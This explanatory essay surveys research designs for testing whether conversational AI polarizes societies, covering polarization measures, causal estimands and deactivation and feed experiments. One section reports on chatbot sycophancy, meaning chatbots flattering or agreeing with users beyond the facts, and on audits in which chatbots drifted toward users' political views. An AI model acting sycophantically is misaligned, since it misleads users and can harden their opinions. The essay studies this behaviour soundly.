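# Research designs for finding out whether conversational AI polarizes societies

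## What it means to say that chatbots polarize a society

Political polarization is the division of a population into camps that hold opposed views, dislike each other, or both. For more than a decade, people blamed social media for it more than any other technology. Since late 2022, they have also suspected chatbots, general-purpose AI systems that people talk to in ordinary language. OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reports more than a billion monthly users for Gemini, according to figures collected by Kotran (2026) in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* It is less clear how many of these people use chatbots for politics. Polls put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information anywhere from 8% to 40%, depending on the question, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post from Princeton University's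 Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

Nobody yet knows whether talking to chatbots makes citizens more polarized or less. Two experiments that followed chatbot users over several weeks appeared in November 2026, but neither had political polarization as its main outcome. The precedent of social media is discouraging, because researchers still disagree on whether the platforms cause polarization, amplify it or only make it visible, as Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*. The question is hard partly because "polarize" can refer to several kinds of change and "cause" can involve several kinds of comparison.

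### Feelings, policy views and extremity

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other side. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party. Someone who gives their own party 90 and the opposing party 10 scores 80, in an example from AlphaGalileo's *Is Political Polarization Dangerous?*, a press release on a 2026 study of nine democracies. In countries with more than two parties, researchers have to choose which one counts as the other side. That study used the party each person liked least.

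In the United States, the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, according to Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*. That is about half a degree a year, a useful yardstick for experiments that report their results in thermometer points. The gap grew because Americans came to dislike the other party, not because they came to like their own more. Between 2012 and 2016 it shrank because people cooled towards their own party, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that opponents get on better.

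Survey answers about feelings have limits, so political scientists have tried other measures. One is social distance. In 1960 only 4–5% of Americans said they would be upset if their child married someone from the other party, and by 2010 a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said so. But opposition falls sharply once people hear that the future in-law rarely talks about politics, so the question partly measures a dislike of politics in general. Researchers have also tested behaviour. In one experiment, partisans chose between two applicants for a college scholarship, and about 80% on each side picked the applicant from their own party. Iyengar and colleagues note that behavioural tests like this have no long history, so anyone comparing the years before chatbots with the years after will mostly have to rely on the feeling thermometer.

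Issue polarization is the distance between the policy views of opposing groups. Researchers measure it by placing people's answers on a policy scale and subtracting one group's average from the other's. They disagree about the basic facts. One camp says that the number of moderates has fallen and that the average distance between how ordinary Democrats and Republicans place themselves ideologically nearly doubled between 1972 and 2004. The other maintains that the median citizen is still a centrist on most issues. The two camps contradict each other on the number of moderates, but the doubled distance is compatible with a centrist median, because sorting alone can widen the gap between group averages. If conservatives leave the Democrats and liberals leave the Republicans, the parties move apart even though nobody changes their mind. It therefore helps to report the spread of views across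 the whole population alongside the gap between the groups.

Attitude extremity is how far one person's view lies from the midpoint of a scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who moves from 70 to 80 becomes 10 points more extreme, as does someone who moves from 30 to 20. Terminology varies. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, call a change in this distance "attitude polarization". They also measure perceived issue polarization, which is how far apart people think the two parties stand.

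Their experiment shows that some of these quantities can change while others don't. In it, 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans each discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. Compared with that group, people whose chatbot supported the other party but agreed with them ended with a thermometer gap 5.29 points smaller, from a starting average of 47.5, and thought the parties stood 9.64 points closer on the issue. Their own positions did not measurably change. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them also narrowed the thermometer gap, by 3.12 points, but mostly by making people cooler towards their own party. On the yardstick above, the 5.29-point reduction reverses about a decade of American drift, but it had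 disappeared when Kim and colleagues surveyed people again at least four weeks later.

Feelings and views can even move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) attributes both effects in its title to ChatGPT's influence on online replies. Its evidence is the slant and civility of the text, though, and a more polite reply doesn't necessarily mean that the writer feels warmer toward the other side.

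### Moving opinions without polarizing them

Suppose half of a population stands at −1 on some policy and half at +1, with 0 as the midpoint. The gap between the two groups is 2.0. Everyone then uses a chatbot that shifts each person's view by 0.1. The table shows the results for three directions of shift.

| Direction of shift | Left group | Right group | Average change, everyone | Gap | Average extremity |
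| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting point) | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Outwards | −1.1 | +1.1 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Everyone to the right | −0.9 | +1.1 | +0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Against each user's view | −0.9 | +0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in all three cases, since every user moves by 0.1, but only the outward push polarizes. A chatbot that moved a whole country to the right could decide an election, which would be serious, but the two sides would remain as far apart as before. The standard deviation (SD), which measures the typical spread of answers in a sample and is a common unit for effect sizes, shows the same pattern. From a starting value of 1.0, it rises to 1.1 with the outward push, stays the same when everyone moves in one direction, and falls to 0.9 with the inward push.

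The column of average changes is a trap. A researcher who reports only the average effect over everyone finds nothing in the two cases where the gap changed, and finds an effect in the one case where it stayed put. The quantity that matters for issue polarization is a difference between two effects:

change in gap = (average effect on the right group) − (average effect on the left group)

With the outward push that is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2. With the uniform push it is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

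In this example extremity and the gap rise and fall together, but only because everyone in a group holds the same view. Suppose instead that the issue divides each party internally. Half the members of the first party are at −1.5 and half at +0.5, while half the members of the second are at +1.5 and half at −0.5. The party averages are −0.5 and +0.5, a gap of 1.0. A chatbot that agrees with everybody and pushes each person 0.1 further from the midpoint leaves the first party at −1.6 and +0.6 and the second at +1.6 and −0.6. Everyone is now more extreme, but the party averages have not changed. So an experiment in which a chatbot makes people more extreme is evidence about the gap between parties only for issues that already divide people along party lines.

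### What an effect is, and how an experiment estimates it

The causal effect of a chatbot on a person's view is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the view they would hold if they used the chatbot and Y(0) is the view they would hold if they didn't. Only one of these situations ever happens, so nobody can observe the difference directly. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example that we will never know how politics would have unfolded without Facebook or Twitter.

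Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't is a poor way to measure the effect of chatbots, because the two groups may already have differed in age, schooling or interest in politics. Randomly assigning who gets a chatbot avoids this problem, because the groups will on average start out alike in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure. The difference between their average outcomes is then an unbiased estimate of the chatbot's average effect, but it does not show how the chatbot affected any particular person.

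People in a randomized study don't always do what they are assigned to do. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, has a worked example that roughly fits a chatbot study. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to use a chatbot and another 100 to go without. Of the first 100, 80 use it and 20 never open it. The average outcome is 50 in the first group and 10 in the second.

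The intention-to-treat effect is the plain difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied: 50 − 10 = 40. It is tempting to compare the 80 actual users with the 120 non-users instead, but the 20 people who ignored their assignment are probably unlike the rest, and that comparison would throw away what the coin toss achieved. The complier average causal effect is the effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it. To get it, divide by the share of compliers:

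complier average causal effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ share of compliers = 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50

The division is valid only if assignment by itself has no effect on answers, so that the 20 who never opened the chatbot would have answered the same in either group. This assumption, called the exclusion restriction, can fail. Paying people to give up ChatGPT may make them think about AI, which could change their answers even if they secretly keep using it. The nine-country study depends on a similar assumption. Its researchers asked a third of the participants to name three things they had in common with political opponents. This shrank the thermometer gap by 3 to 10 points everywhere except in the United States, where it had no effect. Support for democratic norms also rose, and AlphaGalileo quotes one of the researchers concluding that polarization weakens such support. That conclusion follows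 only if listing common ground affects democratic attitudes solely through warmer feelings toward opponents.

Compliers may also be unusual people. In one study of childbearing and work, cited by EGAP, they made up 6% of the population. People who will give up a chatbot for a modest payment are plausibly those who would miss it least, so the effect on them may differ from the effect on someone who consults it every morning.

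It is therefore worth fixing the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to measure, before collecting any data. An estimand specifies whose outcome is measured, under which two conditions, and over what time. *What Is Your Estimand?*, a methods article, recommends defining it without reference to any statistical model. "The effect of ChatGPT on polarization" is too vague to qualify, but a study could estimate "the average difference in the thermometer gap among US adults who use ChatGPT weekly, after eight weeks with its memory on rather than off."

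### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that chatbots polarize may mean that using a chatbot changes its user. The comparison is then between two worlds that differ only in whether one person uses a chatbot. An experiment on individuals can test this.

They may mean that a design feature changes a chatbot's users. One such feature is personalization, in which the chatbot uses earlier conversations or account details to shape its answers. Here both worlds contain the chatbot, and only the setting differs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues urge social media researchers to concentrate on such questions, because no government is going to remove social media from a whole population, while a company or a regulator can change a feature. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. But these comparisons don't measure a chatbot's total effect, so finding that a memory setting is harmless wouldn't show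 that the chatbot as a whole is harmless.

To say that chatbots polarize a society can also mean that their arrival made the whole society more polarized. Testing this claim requires a comparison with a society that never had chatbots, which experiments on individuals cannot provide. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that researchers would have to randomize "at the scale of societies or (ideally) worlds". They object that experiments on individuals are nonetheless used to answer the question about society, on the unstated assumption that the long-run effect on a society is the sum of the short-run effects on its members.

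Suppose a chatbot pushes everyone who uses it for election information outwards by 0.1 and affects nobody else. In the population that starts with a gap of 2.0, adding up these individual effects raises the gap to 2.016 if 8% of people on each side use it that way, and to 2.08 if 40% do. But users also talk to non-users (known as interference), newspapers may lose readers to chatbots, and campaigns may start writing for chatbots. These changes would affect both users and non-users, so comparing the two groups could miss them completely. The national effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of the individual effects, or have the opposite sign.

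### How chatbots might widen or narrow the divide

Much of the evidence for the proposed ways chatbots could polarize a society concerns what they write, which is only the first step towards affecting the people who read it.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts warrant. If a chatbot agrees with both left-wing and right-wing users, and agreement hardens opinions, it pushes both outward, towards more extreme views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people supporting the claim that agreement hardens opinions. *AI Pandering* (2026) tests for such agreement with an audit of ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok. An audit sends planned questions to a system and records the answers. Language models playing political characters acted as the users, and the chatbots drifted towards the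 character's starting view in 60–90% of conversations.

A chatbot can slant its answers towards a user's politics even when the user voices no opinion, because it may have picked up their politics from earlier conversations. In preliminary results from 160 users, CITP found that ChatGPT's answers leaned 0.10 SD further towards the user's own party with memory on than with it off. That shift is small, and the audit did not test whether it changed anyone's views.

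A third possibility is that people sort themselves among rival partisan chatbots, as they have among television channels. Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, reports on a comparison of six chatbots that handled political questions very differently, some with a clearer partisan slant than others. The gap widens if left-leaning people choose a left-leaning chatbot and right-leaning people choose a right-leaning one. If everybody uses the same slanted chatbot, the result is the uniform shift, which leaves the gap unchanged.

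The main counterargument is that chatbots give everyone roughly the same facts. Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that companies train their models on very similar text, so the models converge on one picture of reality and often present it even to audiences who would rather hear something else. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the writer Dan Williams, who calls chatbots a "technocratising force" that returns influence to experts. Shared answers can narrow the divide only if both sides accept them, and a group that already distrusts experts might distrust the chatbot too.

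The best-known attempt to quantify this is a simulation by Burn-Murdoch in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times article of March 2026. It found that the leading chatbots all nudge people away from extreme positions. The critic James Rosen-Birch, in UnHerd (2026), objected that the users were simulated and that the size of the nudge was assumed, with each user's new opinion set at 80% the old one and 20% the chatbot's answer. That rule settles much of the result in advance. If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, users at −1 and +1 end up 1.6 apart instead of 2.0, whatever the answer is. If it only echoes each user, the gap stays at 2.0. It can widen the gap only by giving answers more extreme than the users' own views, so the rule cannot represent a person whose view hardens because someone agreed with them. The simulation is informative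 about whether chatbots' answers are more moderate than people's opinions, but it is much weaker evidence of how those answers affect opinions.

Chatbots can also explain the other side's case patiently and without social consequences for the listener, which could bring people's views closer together if they listen. But they may not want to. Kim and colleagues found that people rated a conversation with a disagreeing chatbot from their own party 0.80 points lower, on a five-point satisfaction scale, than one with a chatbot that agreed. A company that wants its users to return therefore has a reason to keep its chatbot from disagreeing with them.

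The last way chatbots could affect polarization is by taking time away from social media. Kotran argues that people who turn to a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed get information from better sources, and less of it from the polarizing fringe. The effect could be large, since a Pew survey that Kotran cites found that a quarter of US adults now use chatbots daily. But the survey doesn't show that people use chatbots in place of social media. They may be spending less time on television, web search or work, and as much as before on their feeds. The argument also assumes that feeds were polarizing people, which social media researchers have not settled.

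## Experiments that take the technology away

A deactivation experiment is a randomized study in which researchers pay some users of a product to stop using it temporarily, then compare them with users who continue. Since 2018, social scientists have run at least six of these experiments on Facebook that measured political or ethnic attitudes. In November 2026, a team led from Stanford published one on chatbots. The design can test whether a product changes its users, but it cannot measure the product's effect on a whole society.

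### How the design works

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of these experiments, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The smaller studies follow much the same steps.

Meta, which owns both platforms, put invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users. About 673,000 clicked, and 52,821 of those agreed to take part and to leave Facebook for the money offered. The final sample, about one in 530 of the people invited, included only those who also finished the opening survey, used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, and had platform data that the researchers could link to their answers. These participants were more liberal and more interested in civic life than Facebook users in general, so the researchers gave under-represented groups more weight. Weighting can correct for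 differences in party or schooling, but not for unmeasured ones, such as how much a person would miss Facebook.

The size of the payment also affects who takes part. Allcott and colleagues offered $25 for one week off and $150 for six weeks. Anyone who would have wanted $500 didn't enter the study, so the results don't apply to them.

After the opening survey, the researchers randomly assigned 27% of participants to the six-week group and 73% to a comparison group. A place in the six-week group cost six times as much, so they made the comparison group larger to get more precision per dollar.

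The comparison group also left Facebook, but only for the first week. If only one group had left, its members might have guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly, or dropped out at a different rate. Because both groups took a break, their experiences differ only in length and payment. The drawback is that the study measures only the effect of five additional weeks, so it cannot detect any lasting effect of the first week, which both groups would share.

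To check compliance, the researchers used Meta's own logs. They counted a day as a Facebook day if the person logged in and saw at least five pieces of content. The comparison group, once back, used Facebook on about 90% of days, and the six-week group on 15–20%. Each person received a score:

compliance = (comparison group's share of days − person's share of days) ÷ comparison group's share of days

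Someone who never logged in scores 1, and someone who used Facebook on 18% of days scores (90 − 18) ÷ 90 = 0.8. Scoring people this way extends the complier average causal effect to those who cut down without stopping. The payment reduced use by about 83%, so the effect of stopping completely is roughly the intention-to-treat effect divided by 0.83.

Surveys followed just after the election and again in December. In the Facebook study, 91% of the six-week group and 89% of the comparison group answered the first. Even a small difference like this can bias the results if the people who drop out are unusual. Allcott and colleagues calculated a worst case in each direction by deleting the highest or the lowest answers from the six-week group until its response rate matched the comparison group's. The break also changed people's habits. After the payments ended, the six-week group spent 23% less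 time on Facebook than the comparison group, according to the logs.

### What happened when people left Facebook

Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists ran the first large deactivation study before the 2018 US midterm elections. They randomly assigned some of their 2,897 participants to give up Facebook for a month. Issue polarization fell by 0.10 SD among those who left. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, but this change was not statistically significant.

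The 2020 study was far larger and found smaller effects. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.062 down to almost zero, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030 SD. Neither estimate was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. For issue polarization, the study ruled out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction, which excludes the 0.10 SD effect found in 2018. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people are exposed to a lot of politics during a presidential campaign whether or not they use Facebook, and that the choice of issues may have mattered. Leaving Facebook may also have lowered Trump's net vote, though that estimate did not meet the significance threshold set in advance.

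Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978. The Facebook estimate of 0.031 SD equals about a year and a half of that growth, and the largest effect in its confidence interval equals about three years. If the effect is real, it isn't obviously negligible for five weeks away from one app.

Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. Regard for other ethnic groups fell by 0.24 SD among those who left, compared with those who stayed. The researchers had expected it to rise, because leaving would give people a break from online arguments about the war. The people who left also spent more time with friends and family. Almost the whole decline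 came from towns where one ethnic group predominates, and attitudes didn't change in mixed towns. In towns with one predominant group, Facebook may be one of the few places where people come across members of another.

That explanation is plausible, but Ašimović and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the surprising result. Their sample was also small, and many people dropped out after learning which group they were in, including 92 of the 263 asked to leave Facebook and 64 of the 258 asked to stay. The researchers also excluded anyone who reactivated an account and ignored a final warning, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives. With 353 people remaining, the confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.45 SD. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus and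 found no overall effect. The pattern by type of offline network reappeared only among people who took part in 2021.

Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, used this design during the 2022 French presidential election. They paid 1,117 of 2,246 participants €80 to leave Facebook for about three weeks. Partisan, ideological and social polarization (the last measured by feelings towards people of North African and sub-Saharan background) did not change.

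Compliance was much harder to establish than in 2020. The survey firm checked whether accounts were still inactive but kept no record of how many people it had to remind. Only about 36% of those paid to leave said midway through the study that they weren't checking their feed at all, though some may have thought the question was about their normal habits. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD from being assigned to leave. If only 36% stopped, and cutting down did nothing, the effect on those who stopped would have to be about 0.39 SD (0.14 ÷ 0.36) for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

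The most recent US study covers the 2024 presidential election. In *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything*, Zengin assigned half of 4,971 people to receive an incentive to leave Facebook for the final two weeks before the election. The conference abstract reports little evidence of dramatic harm from Facebook but gives no effect sizes.

| Study | Time off (comparison group) | People randomized | Change among those who left |
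| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US midterms, 2018 | A month (none) | 2,897 | Issue polarization −0.10 SD; affective −0.06 SD, not significant |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | One week (none) | 556 | Regard for other ethnic groups −0.24 SD |
| US election 2020, Facebook | Six weeks (one week) | 19,857 | Affective polarization −0.031 SD, not significant; issue within ±0.04 SD |
| US election 2020, Instagram | Six weeks (one week) | 15,585 | Affective polarization −0.030 SD, not significant; issue within ±0.04 SD |
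| French election, 2022 | About three weeks (none) | 2,246 | Close to zero on all three measures |
| US election, 2024 | Two weeks (none) | 4,971 | Little evidence of harm; no sizes given |

Arceneaux and colleagues pooled their results with those of the earlier studies and found an average effect on polarization of about zero. But the average combines feelings about parties with feelings about ethnic groups. It also combines a study in which leaving Facebook reduced division with one in which leaving increased it. An average of zero could mean that Facebook doesn't affect polarization anywhere, or that its effects depend on the country and on whom people spend time with offline.

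*Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader study that may help to separate these possibilities. The team plans to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks. It will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes between groups and well-being, and test whether effects vary with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. *Nature* accepted the paper in principle before the main data collection, which makes an unremarkable result less likely to go unpublished. The team scheduled that data collection for the whole of 2026, so there are no results yet. It has also withheld the findings of its pilot studies, with 894 people in three countries, because it wants academics and the public to predict the outcome. If the 8,000 people are spread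 evenly, each country will have about 350, roughly the number who finished in Bosnia. The estimate for any single country will therefore be rough, and the study will be better at comparing groups of countries.

### Why stopping may not undo using

Researchers could test a language app by recruiting people who have used it for two years and now speak fluent Spanish, paying half of them to pause it for a week, and then giving everyone a Spanish test. If both groups did equally well, that wouldn't mean the app is useless for learning Spanish, because a week's pause doesn't undo two years of lessons.

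Withdrawal asymmetry, or hysteresis, means that removing a technology does not undo the effects of using it. A painkiller's effect wears off, so stopping it soon shows what it was doing, but political attitudes could persist. Someone who became convinced on Facebook in 2016 that the other party is corrupt will probably still think so after five weeks away. An experiment on X's feed has since found an asymmetry of this kind.

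The Facebook results fit this distinction fairly well. In the pooled estimates from Arceneaux and colleagues, leaving Facebook lowered political knowledge by 0.09 SD and raised well-being by 0.05 SD. The knowledge tests mostly asked about events that happened during the experiment. Nobody could have learned about those events beforehand, so taking Facebook away prevented the learning. Attitudes towards parties, however, are usually years old. We would therefore expect an effect on knowledge and none on polarization if Facebook doesn't polarize people, but also if it polarized them long ago and the change lasted.

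Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, while randomized trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Asymmetry could also help explain this mismatch. Another possible explanation is that people who were already polarized use social media more.

Researchers who run deactivation studies know about the problem. Arceneaux and colleagues compare deactivation to pressing a pause button, and note that people who expect to return to Facebook have little reason to form new habits. Allcott and colleagues argue that their results are still informative about the final weeks of a high-profile national election, and that if Facebook contributes to polarization, the effect is either small or takes longer than five weeks to build up. This rules out large effects on partisan hostility that fade within weeks of stopping use, but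 not an effect that accumulated over ten years.

Researchers could partly avoid the problem by asking about political controversies that begin during the experiment, since nobody will have long-held opinions about them. People without the product would form their views from other sources, while the comparison group could also use the product. Part of the withdrawal study would then examine how opinions form. Some of the asymmetry would remain, because both groups would still bring their old party loyalties to the new issue.

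### Two weeks without AI

The first deactivation experiment on general-purpose chatbots is about loneliness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research, and enrolled 625. All of them had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. One group went without AI assistants for fourteen days and the other for one day.

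A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI services. It also read the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, so it could detect ChatGPT use on a phone. For other chatbots on a phone, the researchers had to rely on participants to report their own use. Of those who finished the study, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

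Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group. People in that group also saw others in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD). Their mood, general well-being and working time didn't measurably change. Some wrote that they had asked family members or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended, at 0.16 SD, even though people were free to use AI again.

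The weak point is dropout. In the fourteen-day group, which was offered an $80 bonus, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, which was offered $5.71. The short-abstinence comparison was meant to prevent such a gap, and in the 2020 study it mostly did. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to allow for the dropouts and got similar results, but reweighting can only correct for differences they measured. Applying the 2020 study's worst-case calculation here would mean removing about 14% of the fourteen-day group, either the loneliest or the least lonely. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, that shifts the group's average by about 0.25 SD, more than twice the estimated effect. The real bias is probably much smaller, but dropout could in principle account for the whole result.

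Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness, mood, well-being, social contact, work and AI use. They didn't ask about parties, policies or the news, so their experiment didn't measure polarization. It does show that researchers can get several hundred regular users to give up chatbots for two weeks and can verify much of their compliance. Two of its findings also matter for a political version of the experiment.

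Removing a chatbot may not undo the effects of using it. In this case, loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer. If long use had permanent effects, these people should have recovered least. The effect of chatbots on loneliness therefore seems to be partly reversible within two weeks. Effects on political opinions may be harder to reverse.

The other is that people without chatbots talk to each other more. The Bosnia experiment is a reason to think this could increase polarization. If friends and family mostly share a person's politics, more time with them could harden that person's views. The experiment would then show that giving up chatbots polarizes people, and readers could wrongly conclude that chatbots have a moderating influence, when the actual cause was more time with like-minded people.

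### Designing a version with political outcomes

An experiment could estimate the average effect of six weeks without chatbots, rather than one week, on the thermometer gap among US adults who use a chatbot every day, in the run-up to a national election. Researchers should record the ratings of each party as well as the gap between them. They should also record participants' positions on a fixed list of policies, their opinions on controversies that arise during the six weeks, and the political leanings of the people they talk to. Participants could share their chat histories before the experiment starts, as some of Zhao's did, so that researchers could separately analyze those who ask chatbots about politics. This group may be small, since 84% of Zhao's participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

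The sample would have to be much larger. Judging by its p-value, the loneliness estimate had a margin of error of about ±0.09 SD, too wide to reliably detect an effect of 0.03 SD, like the ones for Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, so with equally precise measurements, an 80% chance of detecting an effect takes about 2,800 people for 0.06 SD and about 11,000 for 0.03 SD. Zhao's participants could earn about $65 each on average, so paying 11,000 people would cost about $700,000 for two weeks and considerably more for six.

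#### What people use instead

No deactivation study compares a product with nothing. It compares the product with whatever people do in its place:

effect of stopping = effect of the substitutes − effect of the chatbot

Both terms on the right are relative to getting no political information at all. Suppose chatbots narrow the thermometer gap by 1 point, social media widens it by 2 and ordinary search doesn't change it. The gap then widens by 1 point if everyone who gives up chatbots turns to search, and by 3 if they all turn to social media. If chatbots had no effect, a switch to social media would still widen it by 2. A researcher who knows only that the gap widened can't tell these cases apart.

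In 2020, Allcott and colleagues measured some of this substitution by recording app use on volunteers' phones. The comparison group spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. People who left Facebook spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social media and 1 more on news apps, which accounts for roughly a quarter of that time. The rest went to other apps or to activities the researchers couldn't see. People who left also reported getting political information about 25 times a week rather than 26, so they didn't fully replace what they had been getting from Facebook.

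The same tracking in a chatbot study would test Kotran's argument that chatbots take time away from social media. The argument would gain support if people who lost their chatbot returned to their feeds, and lose some if they mostly asked colleagues or did without an answer.

Researchers could also randomize what people use instead of chatbots. One group could switch to ordinary search, while another gives up both chatbots and social media. Encouraging people to use a substitute probably won't be enough. Arceneaux and colleagues sent messages to half of their deactivation group with advice on finding reliable news and staying civil. Political knowledge improved briefly and then fell back, and polarization didn't change. Zengin encouraged people to install an app with daily reminders to read balanced news, again with mostly null effects. Researchers will need to pay people to use the substitute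 and monitor whether they do, just as they do for the deactivation itself.

#### Can researchers block AI summaries in search?

Someone who gives up ChatGPT and opens a search engine may find an AI-written answer at the top of the page. If the two give much the same answer to a political question, the person's exposure to AI answers has barely changed, and the estimated effect shrinks towards zero.

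Zhao and colleagues blocked services by web domain. This works for a site devoted to a chatbot, but not for a summary inside a search page or a chatbot built into a social network, because blocking the domain removes the whole search engine or social network. A browser extension could instead hide the part of the search page that holds the summary, as an ad blocker hides advertisements. This is feasible on a computer, but it breaks whenever the search company redesigns its page, and an extension for desktop Chrome doesn't affect a search app on a phone. Complete blocking would probably require software on every device or help from the search companies.

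Researchers may do better to accept some exposure to search summaries and measure its effect. They could hide the summaries for a random half of the people who give up chatbots and leave them visible for the rest. The difference between the two groups would show how much the summaries matter. Failing that, the extension could count how often a summary appears after a political search.

#### How long it must run

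Short experiments partly measure the disruption from losing the technology. In Bosnia, a week without Facebook lowered knowledge of the news by 0.27 SD, compared with 0.19 SD after a month in the 2018 US study. Asimovic and colleagues suggest that people find other sources over time. Other effects take longer to appear. In Zhao's experiment, the difference in daily social contact was still widening when the two weeks ended, and differences in how competent and independent people felt appeared only at the follow-up.

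Two weeks is therefore too short for a political version. Six weeks with a survey every week or two would show whether an effect is fading, growing or level, and a follow-up some months later would show whether it lasts. If the study runs much longer than six weeks, fewer people will agree to give up a tool they need for work, and those who do will be less like ordinary users. Even six weeks might not be enough to reverse opinions that formed over two years.

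### Giving chatbots to people who don't use them

Researchers can also reverse the deactivation design by recruiting people who don't use chatbots and giving some of them access. This tests what happens to people when they start using AI, which is the question behind most worries about it. It also avoids withdrawal asymmetry, because there is no earlier use to undo.

Combining the two designs would measure the asymmetry. Researchers could randomly divide non-users into three groups. One would go without chatbots for twelve weeks, another would use them throughout, and the third would use them for eight weeks and then stop for four. The thermometer gaps below are invented.

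| Group | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never uses a chatbot | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Uses one for all 12 weeks | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Uses one for 8 weeks, then stops | 42.0 | 41.5 |

Suppose that starting to use a chatbot widens the gap by 2 points and that stopping narrows it by 0.5. A deactivation experiment on the same people would detect only the 0.5 points, a quarter of the chatbot's original effect.

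Zhao and colleagues object that such experiments can only reveal effects on new adopters, and that non-users are becoming scarce. Both points are fair. People who still avoid chatbots in late 2026 may be older, busier or hostile to AI, and may not react as the first hundred million users did. The main chatbots also have free versions, so researchers can't stop the comparison group from signing up and would have to pay its members to stay away. Giving out paid subscriptions doesn't solve this, because it mostly measures the difference between a good chatbot and a free one. The first few weeks with a new tool may also be unusual, as people try it out on everything before settling into a routine. Eight weeks might be enough to get past that stage, but many of Zhao's participants had used chatbots for much longer before they stopped.

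## Experiments that change a social media feed

In a feed experiment, people keep using a platform while researchers change which posts it shows them. Participants don't have to give up the platform, so they are easier to recruit than for a deactivation experiment, and many never notice the change. But a feed experiment only tests a design feature, not the whole platform.

The largest of these experiments, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, changed people's feeds but not their political views. Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did change political opinions or feelings.

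### How platforms rank posts and how researchers intervene

Platforms have far more posts than anyone will read. X's system takes posts from the accounts a user follows, adds others from across the platform, and ranks them all by how likely the user is to react to them, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The ranking model used past likes, replies and reposts to learn which posts attract attention, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* explains.

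Suppose, in an invented example, that a platform counts a reply as ten times as valuable as a like:

score = probability of a like + 10 × probability of a reply

If a feed's ranking system gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, a friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An insulting post about a politician with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65, so it appears first, even though nobody programmed the system to favour insults. A chronological feed doesn't score posts and shows the newest post from a followed account first.

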